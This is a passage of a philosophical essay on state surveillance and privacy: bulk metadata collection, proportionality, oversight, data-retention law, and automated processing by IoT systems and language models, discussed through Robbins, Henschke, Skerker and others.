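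Citizens have to rely on someone else for the rest. Robbins and Henschke therefore let representatives receive information on the public's behalf, citing the secret American court that supervises foreign intelligence as an example. But the Snowden affair shows that informing representatives may not be enough. The court had authorised collection, so representatives in their sense had been informed, yet the public had no assurance at all.

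Elected overseers did little better. Sorell, drawing partly on the political scientist Amy Zegart, describes obstacles facing the Senate Intelligence Committee. Only two of the 535 members of one recent Congress had worked for an intelligence service. A former chairman estimated that learning the basics took half a senator's eight-year term on the committee, and voters seldom reward the effort. Members entitled to see secret budgets had to read them at a secure location, and only about half did. In 2008 the committee voted on a law that loosened court control of surveillance, although few of its senators had been fully briefed on the warrantless wiretapping programme the law concerned.

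So transparency can assure people about rules and results, but for methods it can only give them reasons to trust the inspectors. Those reasons are weak if the inspectors lack time, expertise or access. Sorell is right that keeping information from security-cleared senators is hard to defend, because the usual reason for hiding it from the public does not apply to them.

### Weighing records that are trivial one by one

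Oversight needs a standard, usually proportionality. In his chapter on bulk collection in the volume by Miller and colleagues, Robbins takes his account of proportionality from Henschke's 2017 book. An act is wrong if it does harm out of proportion to the good it does, so anyone applying the test needs "specific facts about the costs" and a clear statement of what the act is for. Surveillance that passes the test may still be impermissible for other reasons.

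Metadata make the harm side of the test difficult to assess. If each record counts as harmless, any programme will pass as long as it helps to solve a single case. Assigning each record a tiny harm and multiplying by the number of records leaves out how the records combine. The test therefore makes sense only when applied to the whole collection and how people could use it.

On that basis, one harm is the risk that an analyst, a thief or a later government will learn something damaging from the data. Another is the chilling effect, which can affect people whose records nobody collected. Robbins adds the damage to companies that customers no longer trust. Snowden told people to avoid Dropbox, Google and Facebook, and the email provider ProtonMail advertised that it was outside American and European jurisdiction.

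It may also matter whether the agency intends to collect data from innocent people. In his thesis, Robbins notes that agencies know most of the data come from people with no connection to terrorism. Critics can say that the agency uses these people as a means of finding terrorists, while defenders can call the intrusion a foreseen side effect, like civilian casualties of a strike on a military target. Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) also discuss the difference between intended and foreseen intrusion in their critique of the proportionality principle in *Out of Proportion?*. The comparison with a military strike seems strained for bulk collection. A bomber would be just as successful if no civilians were near the target, but the NSA wanted everybody's records because it did not know in advance which would matter.

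Henschke's demand for a clear purpose limits which benefits can help justify a surveillance programme. If a government justifies the programme by the threat of terrorism, catching tax evaders with it should not count in its favour. Nor should investigations that would have succeeded without it.

By this standard, the American phone-records programme did badly. In January 2014 the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, reported that it could not find a single case involving a terrorist threat to the country in which the programme had changed the outcome of an investigation. In 2015 Congress replaced it with a more targeted programme, which the government abandoned in 2019. *Data Collection Lessons of Cost-Benefit Analysis, Skepticism, and Legal Transparency* attributes the original programme's end to its limited effectiveness. A programme can hardly deter people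 who have never heard of it, which weakens any defence that this one deterred plotters from using phones.

The result does not apply to all bulk collection. Sorell reports that David Anderson, who reviewed Britain's terrorism laws, heard evidence that bulk collection was very useful for discovering new targets and was the country's main weapon against cyberattacks. That evidence came from a review of British powers, and each programme needs its own assessment.

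### Filters and the four stages of collection

Collection is "in bulk" when it is likely to take in many records of people who are not targets, which Robbins treats as a matter of degree. Gathering all the data about a small town where some terrorists are known to live is close to the targeted end. Gathering all the data about everyone who lives in the United States, has entered it or has communicated with someone there is at the other end. Since no individual has been singled out, Robbins thinks the assessment should focus on the filter, the rule that selects which data the agency keeps. A filter for everything to do with Osama bin Laden would have raised few objections, while one for all messages in and out of Syria needs a much better reason.

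It is less obvious when the agency has collected something. Robbins follows an email through four stages:

1. A splitter on the cable copies the email, and government equipment holds the copy for a short time.
2. Filters check the copy, and the system discards it if it does not match.
3. If it matches, it goes into storage on the agency's servers.
4. An analyst runs a search that returns the email, and reads it.

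Robbins places collection at the third stage. At an airport, every bag goes through the scanner, but he would say security staff have collected a bag only when the machine diverts it for inspection. He says this holds only if analysts have no access at the first stage. If the NSA tool XKeyscore works as journalists have described, analysts do have that access, and he thinks the programme would then lack a just cause.

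The airport comparison leaves out assurance. Passengers can see the scanner and know roughly what it is meant to detect, but before 2013 people sending email did not know the splitter was there. Even if Robbins is right that nothing is collected at the first stage, the state still owes people an account of what it does with their messages.

Robbins also thinks the justification for a filter can expire. Even if Britain had once been entitled to collect all traffic in and out of Ireland because of the IRA, it could not justifiably keep the filter running after the threat had faded, just in case the data proved useful. He would require agencies to delete the data a filter has gathered once the filter is no longer justified.

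### Australia's retention law

Australia took a different approach in 2015, with a law requiring telecommunications companies to keep certain records about their customers' communications for two years. *Only the envelope* describes how the prime minister, Tony Abbott, defended the law by comparing the metadata to the outside of an envelope, with the letter inside remaining private.

Comparing metadata to the outside of an envelope is fair for one envelope, but two years of envelopes would show whom someone writes to, how often, and when they began writing to a cancer clinic. The Stanford researchers drew their conclusions from a shorter period, roughly six months of calls and texts. Stanford News reported in 2016 that the American government had recently cut its own search window to 18 months, which is also less than two years.

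Robbins does not discuss the Australian law, but his objections to compulsory retention apply to it. He argues that when a state makes companies keep data they would otherwise delete, the companies are gathering intelligence on its behalf, and they are not the proper authority for that. He adds that the state should not leave data essential to national security with businesses that criminals may hack and whose first concern is profit, and that it should not force anyone to keep data that are not essential.

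The dilemma is less decisive than it looks, because a government might leave essential data with companies so that its agencies have to ask for it. Robbins replies in his thesis that if the company cannot refuse, the difference is only procedural. But the procedure can still be valuable, because a request leaves a record that an auditor can check, while an agency searching its own database may not leave one unless somebody designs the system to record searches.

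His point about just cause is harder to answer. A law that covers every customer doesn't select whose records are retained, so it sits at the untargeted end of his spectrum. It can only be justified on the grounds that some of the records may one day help with a threat nobody has yet identified, and Robbins rejects that reasoning because it would permit collecting everything about everyone. Supporters could say that keeping records is a smaller step than searching them, and that each search can have its own justification. That reply is reasonable, but the case for the law then depends on how strict the controls on searches are.

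Whether a retention law is proportionate then depends on the records that exist only because of the law. Robbins judges the law's harms by these records, so for consistency its benefits should be judged by them too. If a company would have kept last month's call records for billing anyway, an arrest based on them does not support compulsory retention. To defend such a law, a government would have to report how often investigators used records that the company would otherwise have deleted, and whether those records changed the outcome.

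## When machines process the data and no person reads it

Robbins's account of bulk collection ends with an analyst reading someone's email. In many systems, no person reads the personal data, because software both analyses it and acts on the result. For example, a smart lock can open when its owner's phone comes within five metres, without anyone at the manufacturer needing to know that she is home.

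The lock belongs to the internet of things, the network of everyday devices that collect and exchange data. Allhoff and Henschke (2018), in *The Internet of Things*, describe its three main elements as sensors that pick up data, processors that analyse it, and actuators that change something in the physical world. Such a network can therefore affect people physically without anyone looking at information about them.

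In his 2020 article on privacy and state surveillance, Henschke asks what privacy means when a system handles personal information in ways that affect people's lives but no human operator has direct contact with that information. He thinks designers of these systems should take privacy into account, and that the systems give philosophers a reason to reconsider what privacy is.

### Interpersonal and political privacy

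Interpersonal privacy is privacy against other people. In the 2024 book on intelligence institutions, Henschke illustrates it with Tom, who peeps through Carly's window. A philosopher would normally explain what Tom does wrong by pointing to Carly's rights or interests, or to the harm he might do her. In an automated system, no person is watching as Tom does, so Henschke concludes that the system does not necessarily violate interpersonal privacy. It still can, for example if an engineer at a television company opens the recordings a smart television made in someone's living room.

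Political privacy marks out a zone, such as the home, where the state may not intrude on a citizen's sex life, religious meetings or political gatherings. On this conception, personal information matters because of how it "plays a role in the use of state power against its citizens". A state can exercise power through software as well as through police officers, so its use of the internet of things for surveillance may violate political privacy even when no official reads the data.

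The right is *pro tanto*, meaning other considerations can outweigh it. By default the state stays out, and an agency needs a good reason, and usually a warrant, to put a camera in a suspect's house.

Political privacy concerns power that comes from information about a protected part of life, while Sorell's idea of domination applies to any unchecked power, including the power to conscript or imprison. This distinction is a reply to those who might doubt that political privacy is a kind of privacy at all, on the grounds that the wrong lies in the state's power and domination already covers it. A more serious difficulty is that states process personal data automatically all the time, often with good reason. Few people would object to a tax office's computer comparing a return with an employer's records. Henschke can say that the state has a justification in such cases, but then the concept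 only tells us that a justification is needed, and the hard part is deciding what counts as one.

### A smart meter and the police

To test the distinction with an example that isn't Henschke's, suppose Nadia's electricity meter sends her supplier a reading every half hour, and the supplier's software uses the readings to calculate her bill. The supplier gives the police the readings for the whole city, and police software searches them for the heavy, steady use typical of an indoor cannabis farm. It flags Nadia's address because she keeps tropical fish under bright lights, and it automatically schedules a visit. The officer who knocks on her door has a list of addresses but has never seen a meter reading. Later, a detective opens her file and can see roughly when she gets up, showers and goes to bed.

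On Macnish's access account, Nadia loses no privacy while only software handles the readings, but she clearly loses some when the detective opens her file. The officer's visit is harder to classify. He knows that her address is on a list, but the suspicion behind it is false, so it is unclear what private fact about her he has learned, even though her data led to his visit.

Macnish doesn't have to approve of that. His criticism of government surveillance does not centre on privacy, so he could say that the police treated Nadia unfairly, or that they had too much power over her. He and Henschke both have articles in *The Ethics of State Mass Surveillance* (2020), a special issue of *Moral Philosophy and Politics*. Their disagreement is partly about what to call the wrong. The name can matter in practice, because Nadia may have no claim under a law that protects only privacy until the detective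 opens the file.

### Skerker's test

Skerker (2016), in *Moral Concerns with Cyberespionage*, also holds that software alone cannot infringe privacy, and he gives a detailed argument for it. He sets three conditions for an infringement:

1. Someone collects a significant amount of information that the person would not ordinarily reveal to a stranger. Many mundane facts can meet this condition together.
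2. The information is attached to a particular person.
3. A person eventually knows it.

He defends the third condition by arguing that only beings who can limit their own actions out of respect for others' rights can infringe those rights. A falling boulder can injure someone but cannot infringe her rights, and he thinks the same is true of a machine.

Skerker applies the test to keyword searches, in which computers scan huge numbers of messages for names or phrases that interest an intelligence agency. In his view, the automated search meets none of the conditions. It typically captures a small fragment, like a sentence overheard from a passer-by on the phone. The fragment is linked only to a phone or internet number, and no human has seen it. He compares even a message that an analyst reads to an unaddressed love letter found in the street, which gives the finder no power over anyone in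 particular. The infringement begins when investigators connect the messages to an identified person.

An infringement can still be justified if it passes what Skerker calls the security standard. Under this standard, the state identifies the most reliable, effective, proportionate and efficient ways available to keep people relatively free from rights violations, then chooses the one that best respects rights. The standard rests on what an autonomous person would have to accept for her own protection. Skerker tentatively concludes that keyword searches can pass in a just liberal state that faces serious threats. A programme would fail if it produced too many false positives, if its analysts were poorly trained or if the state had little need for it.

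Henschke is more cautious about metadata. He compares mapping a region's calls to a new policeman standing at a small-town crossroads and noticing who visits whom without knowing their names. The map alone does not infringe anyone's privacy, but stored metadata give a government opportunities for abuse. Whether a government may collect metadata depends on the threat and on how trustworthy and competent that government is.

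The second condition offers little protection in practice, because numbers are easy to connect to people and Nadia's meter readings come with an address. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third condition. Skerker is right that a machine has no duties, but the state that runs it does. He partly concedes this when he says the elements of an infringement may be present once we consider the designer's aims. He also thinks a programme has to be judged as a whole, since the automated search exists to supply the later investigation. If so, it is hard to see why the state's responsibility to Nadia should start only when the detective opens her file.

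Applied to her meter, the three accounts give these results:

| What happens | Macnish's access account | Skerker's test | Henschke's political privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's software calculates the bill | no loss | no infringement | not at stake |
| Police software searches the whole city's readings | no loss | no infringement | at stake |
| An officer visits a flagged address | unclear | unclear | at stake |
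| A detective reads Nadia's file | loss | infringement, possibly justified | at stake |

*Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) offers British investigators advice that falls between these positions. It sets out a framework for judging whether automated analysis of data that an agency already holds is proportionate, based on legal research and on interviews and focus groups with 14 people, mostly from government and law enforcement. Human inspection is one of its six factors, alongside the datasets, the results, the design of the tool, the management of the data, and timelines and resources. An agency would therefore consider whether a person sees the data, but the answer would not settle whether there had been an intrusion. This seems more sensible than making the judgment depend entirely on whether a person reads the data, although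 the sample was small and the participants were mainly practitioners.

### What customers agree to

Nadia accepted the supplier's terms, but Allhoff and Henschke doubt that such agreements amount to informed consent. They take the standard from medicine, where a patient doesn't need to understand a drug's chemistry but does need to know that it may cause nausea. She can also ask her doctor questions. User licences are usually too long and technical for most people to read, yet too generic to explain what will happen to a particular user's data, and users usually have nobody at the company to ask about them. Customers also often have no real alternative to clicking "accept".

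This also weakens one of Skerker's arguments. Because people tolerate phone companies holding their metadata, he infers that they do not regard it as very sensitive. If most customers have not read the terms and could not realistically refuse them, their tolerance is weak evidence of how sensitive they think it is.

Allhoff and Henschke give the example of a smart sex toy whose maker collected users' preferred settings and the dates and times of use, apparently without permission. An American customer sued in 2016. That information was plainly intimate, but ordinary household readings can become intimate too, as with the showers on Anne's base. If a coffee machine that normally runs once on a Friday morning runs twice, and the smart shower is used more than usual, the resident may have had an overnight guest.

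Even valid consent to a supplier's use of data would not automatically extend to the police. Allhoff and Henschke cite *Carpenter v. United States*, in which police used phone-tower records to place a suspect near a series of robberies. The Supreme Court held that the police should have obtained a warrant first, even though the phone company already had the records.

Henschke's 2020 distinction between interpersonal and political privacy does not cover companies. Suppose the supplier's software concludes from Nadia's readings that she is at home all day and raises her price, without any employee looking at them. Neither Tom nor the state is involved, so neither kind of privacy seems to have been violated. In chapter 8 of the 2024 book, "Privacy as Digital Sovereignty", Henschke adds the relationship between a company and its customers to address this gap. A state's authority to enter people's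 private lives comes from the social contract, under which citizens give up some freedoms in return for goods such as security. A company's authority comes from a "social licence", the continuing acceptance of the community.

A social licence is weaker than individual consent, because a town may accept smart meters while Nadia objects to hers. People also cannot withdraw their acceptance of something they don't know about, so the licence means little unless the company explains what its software does. Robbins and Henschke call a similar problem a lack of assurance, but customers cannot vote a company out.

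### Spying across borders

In the same chapter, Henschke considers what happens when a foreign state takes the data. In 2019 the Australian National University disclosed that intruders had accessed 19 years of information about staff, students and visitors, including bank and passport details. Henschke argues that neither political privacy nor people's relationship with companies fits this case. The victims have no social contract with a foreign government, so they cannot withdraw their support from it. They can improve their own security, but hacking back may be illegal.

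He therefore adds international privacy, in which the main parties are states. If a foreign agency violates an Australian's privacy, the Australian government is responsible for taking up the matter. Governments should also treat cybersecurity as part of protecting privacy, by funding emergency response teams and teaching the public basic precautions. This is what he means by digital sovereignty.

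One objection is that the new category is unnecessary because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already protects everyone from arbitrary interference with their privacy. Henschke accepts that the victim's privacy has been violated, but he thinks treating the case as one person wronging another gives no guidance on how intelligence agencies should behave. He proposes reciprocity between states as the guiding principle but leaves open how it would work.

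In Skerker's more definite version, anyone who accepts her own state's spying on foreign threats must accept that other states may do the same to her. As a rule of thumb, agencies should use the same methods abroad as at home, so if they need a warrant to intercept a resident's calls, they should need one for a foreigner's too. American practice differs sharply. The rule is also uncomfortable, because a poorer state may have only crude methods. An American charity worker told Skerker that Uzbekistan's security service recorded all visiting foreigners' calls on old equipment that could hold only thirty minutes, and cut the calls off after that. Skerker thinks his standard can probably justify Western interception of Uzbek targets, in which case Western visitors must put up with the same from Uzbekistan.

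Skerker's rule gives foreigners a claim of their own, while Henschke's approach makes their protection depend on their government. That is little help to someone whose government is weak or is passing her data to the foreign agency.

### Faces and encrypted messages

Chapter 10, which Henschke wrote with Patrick Walsh and Roger Bradbury, describes a real system that came close to processing data without any person reading it. Bunnings, an Australian chain of hardware stores, used facial recognition to spot customers it had banned for threatening or attacking staff. The software had to scan the face of everyone who entered, but the managing director said the system did not retain images of regular customers. In 2022 Bunnings and other retailers stopped using the technology after a public backlash and an investigation by the privacy regulator.

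On the access account, an ordinary shopper lost no privacy if the system worked as described. The backlash doesn't prove that account wrong, since shoppers may have doubted that the images were deleted or feared that the shop would use them for something else. But a law can apply even if no person looks at the data. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois case over software that scanned users' photographs to suggest whom to tag. The plaintiffs complained that Facebook had scanned the photographs without consent.

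The chapter's main concern with facial recognition is the safety of intelligence officers. An officer working under a false name may, like Claire, appear in old photographs online. If her agency removes them, the empty history looks suspicious, and inventing a new history may require help from social media companies. Since she can do little about this alone, the authors hold the agency responsible for protecting her. They also briefly discuss Amazon's Ring doorbells, where people disagree about whether the police should have access to private camera footage. They cite a 2022 *Wired* article reporting that Amazon had given police Ring videos without warrants.

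The authors decline to give a single rule on encryption. They discuss An0m, a supposedly secure phone that the FBI and the Australian police secretly controlled. About 12,000 people in 90 countries bought one, and the system copied every message to the police. The authors think breaking encryption can be warranted in cases like this. They are more worried by a 2018 Australian law that lets agencies require technology companies to help them access encrypted messages. The head of the agency only has to be satisfied that a request is reasonable, proportionate and feasible, and independent oversight comes afterwards.

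They accept that agencies need some discretion, but want agencies to account for their decisions both before and after using it. They also say that citizens who reject weaker encryption must accept some added risk from criminals and terrorists who use encryption too. The same accountability would suit Nadia's case. Even if nobody read her data before the software sent an officer to her door, someone should have to answer for the decision to let the software do that.

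### Software that can summarise a life

The keyword searches Skerker describes looked for particular strings of text, so he could fairly say that, to the computer, the suspect phrases "are not even words". Today's language models can process years of someone's messages and produce a readable account of their friendships, health and politics. Henschke's 2020 article is about the internet of things, so applying his distinction to these models extends his argument.

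Philosophers disagree about whether models understand anything, and Skerker could reply that even a model that understood language would lack duties. But political privacy doesn't depend on whether the model understands. If a police force can type in Nadia's name and receive a description of her life, it has gained power over her either way.

Skerker's first two conditions give little reassurance when a language model processes the data, because it can work through whole conversations, where a keyword search picks out a sentence, and connect them to a name. He also suggests that before an analyst sees anything, further software probably gathers other messages from the same source and compares them with places of interest. He counts this filtering in the programme's favour because it spares innocent people from human attention. But the filtering works by aggregation, and with a language model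 the resulting portrait may be complete before anyone looks at it. That leaves only the third condition as a reason not to call it an infringement.

The access account works better once someone reads the summary. An officer who spends a minute on a page drawn from ten thousand messages learns a good deal about Nadia without opening any of them. On this account, she loses no privacy until he reads the page, however easily he could ask for it. Sorell's comparison of unread records to buried letters also becomes less reassuring, because a model can search far more records than analysts could.

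Automation can also protect people. A model that reported only whether a message contained a credible threat might save an officer from reading thousands of innocent ones. Janjeva and colleagues recommend that agencies consider systems that intrude somewhat more at first but reduce intrusion later, if someone finds a way to measure the reduction. They also warn about the cumulative effect of connected systems. If the software that flagged Nadia's meter passes her name to a model that summarises her messages, and the summary puts her on a watch list, an early mistake can affect every later step. Because such tools give probabilistic outputs, an officer who sees only the final list may not know how weak the original evidence was.

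Companies that make AI models can refuse to supply them for some purposes. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came into conflict with the US defence department over domestic surveillance. A company's restrictions may prevent a particular use, but an agency may find another supplier with looser terms. Political privacy is a claim against the state, so the limits that protect it have to bind the state whichever model it uses.
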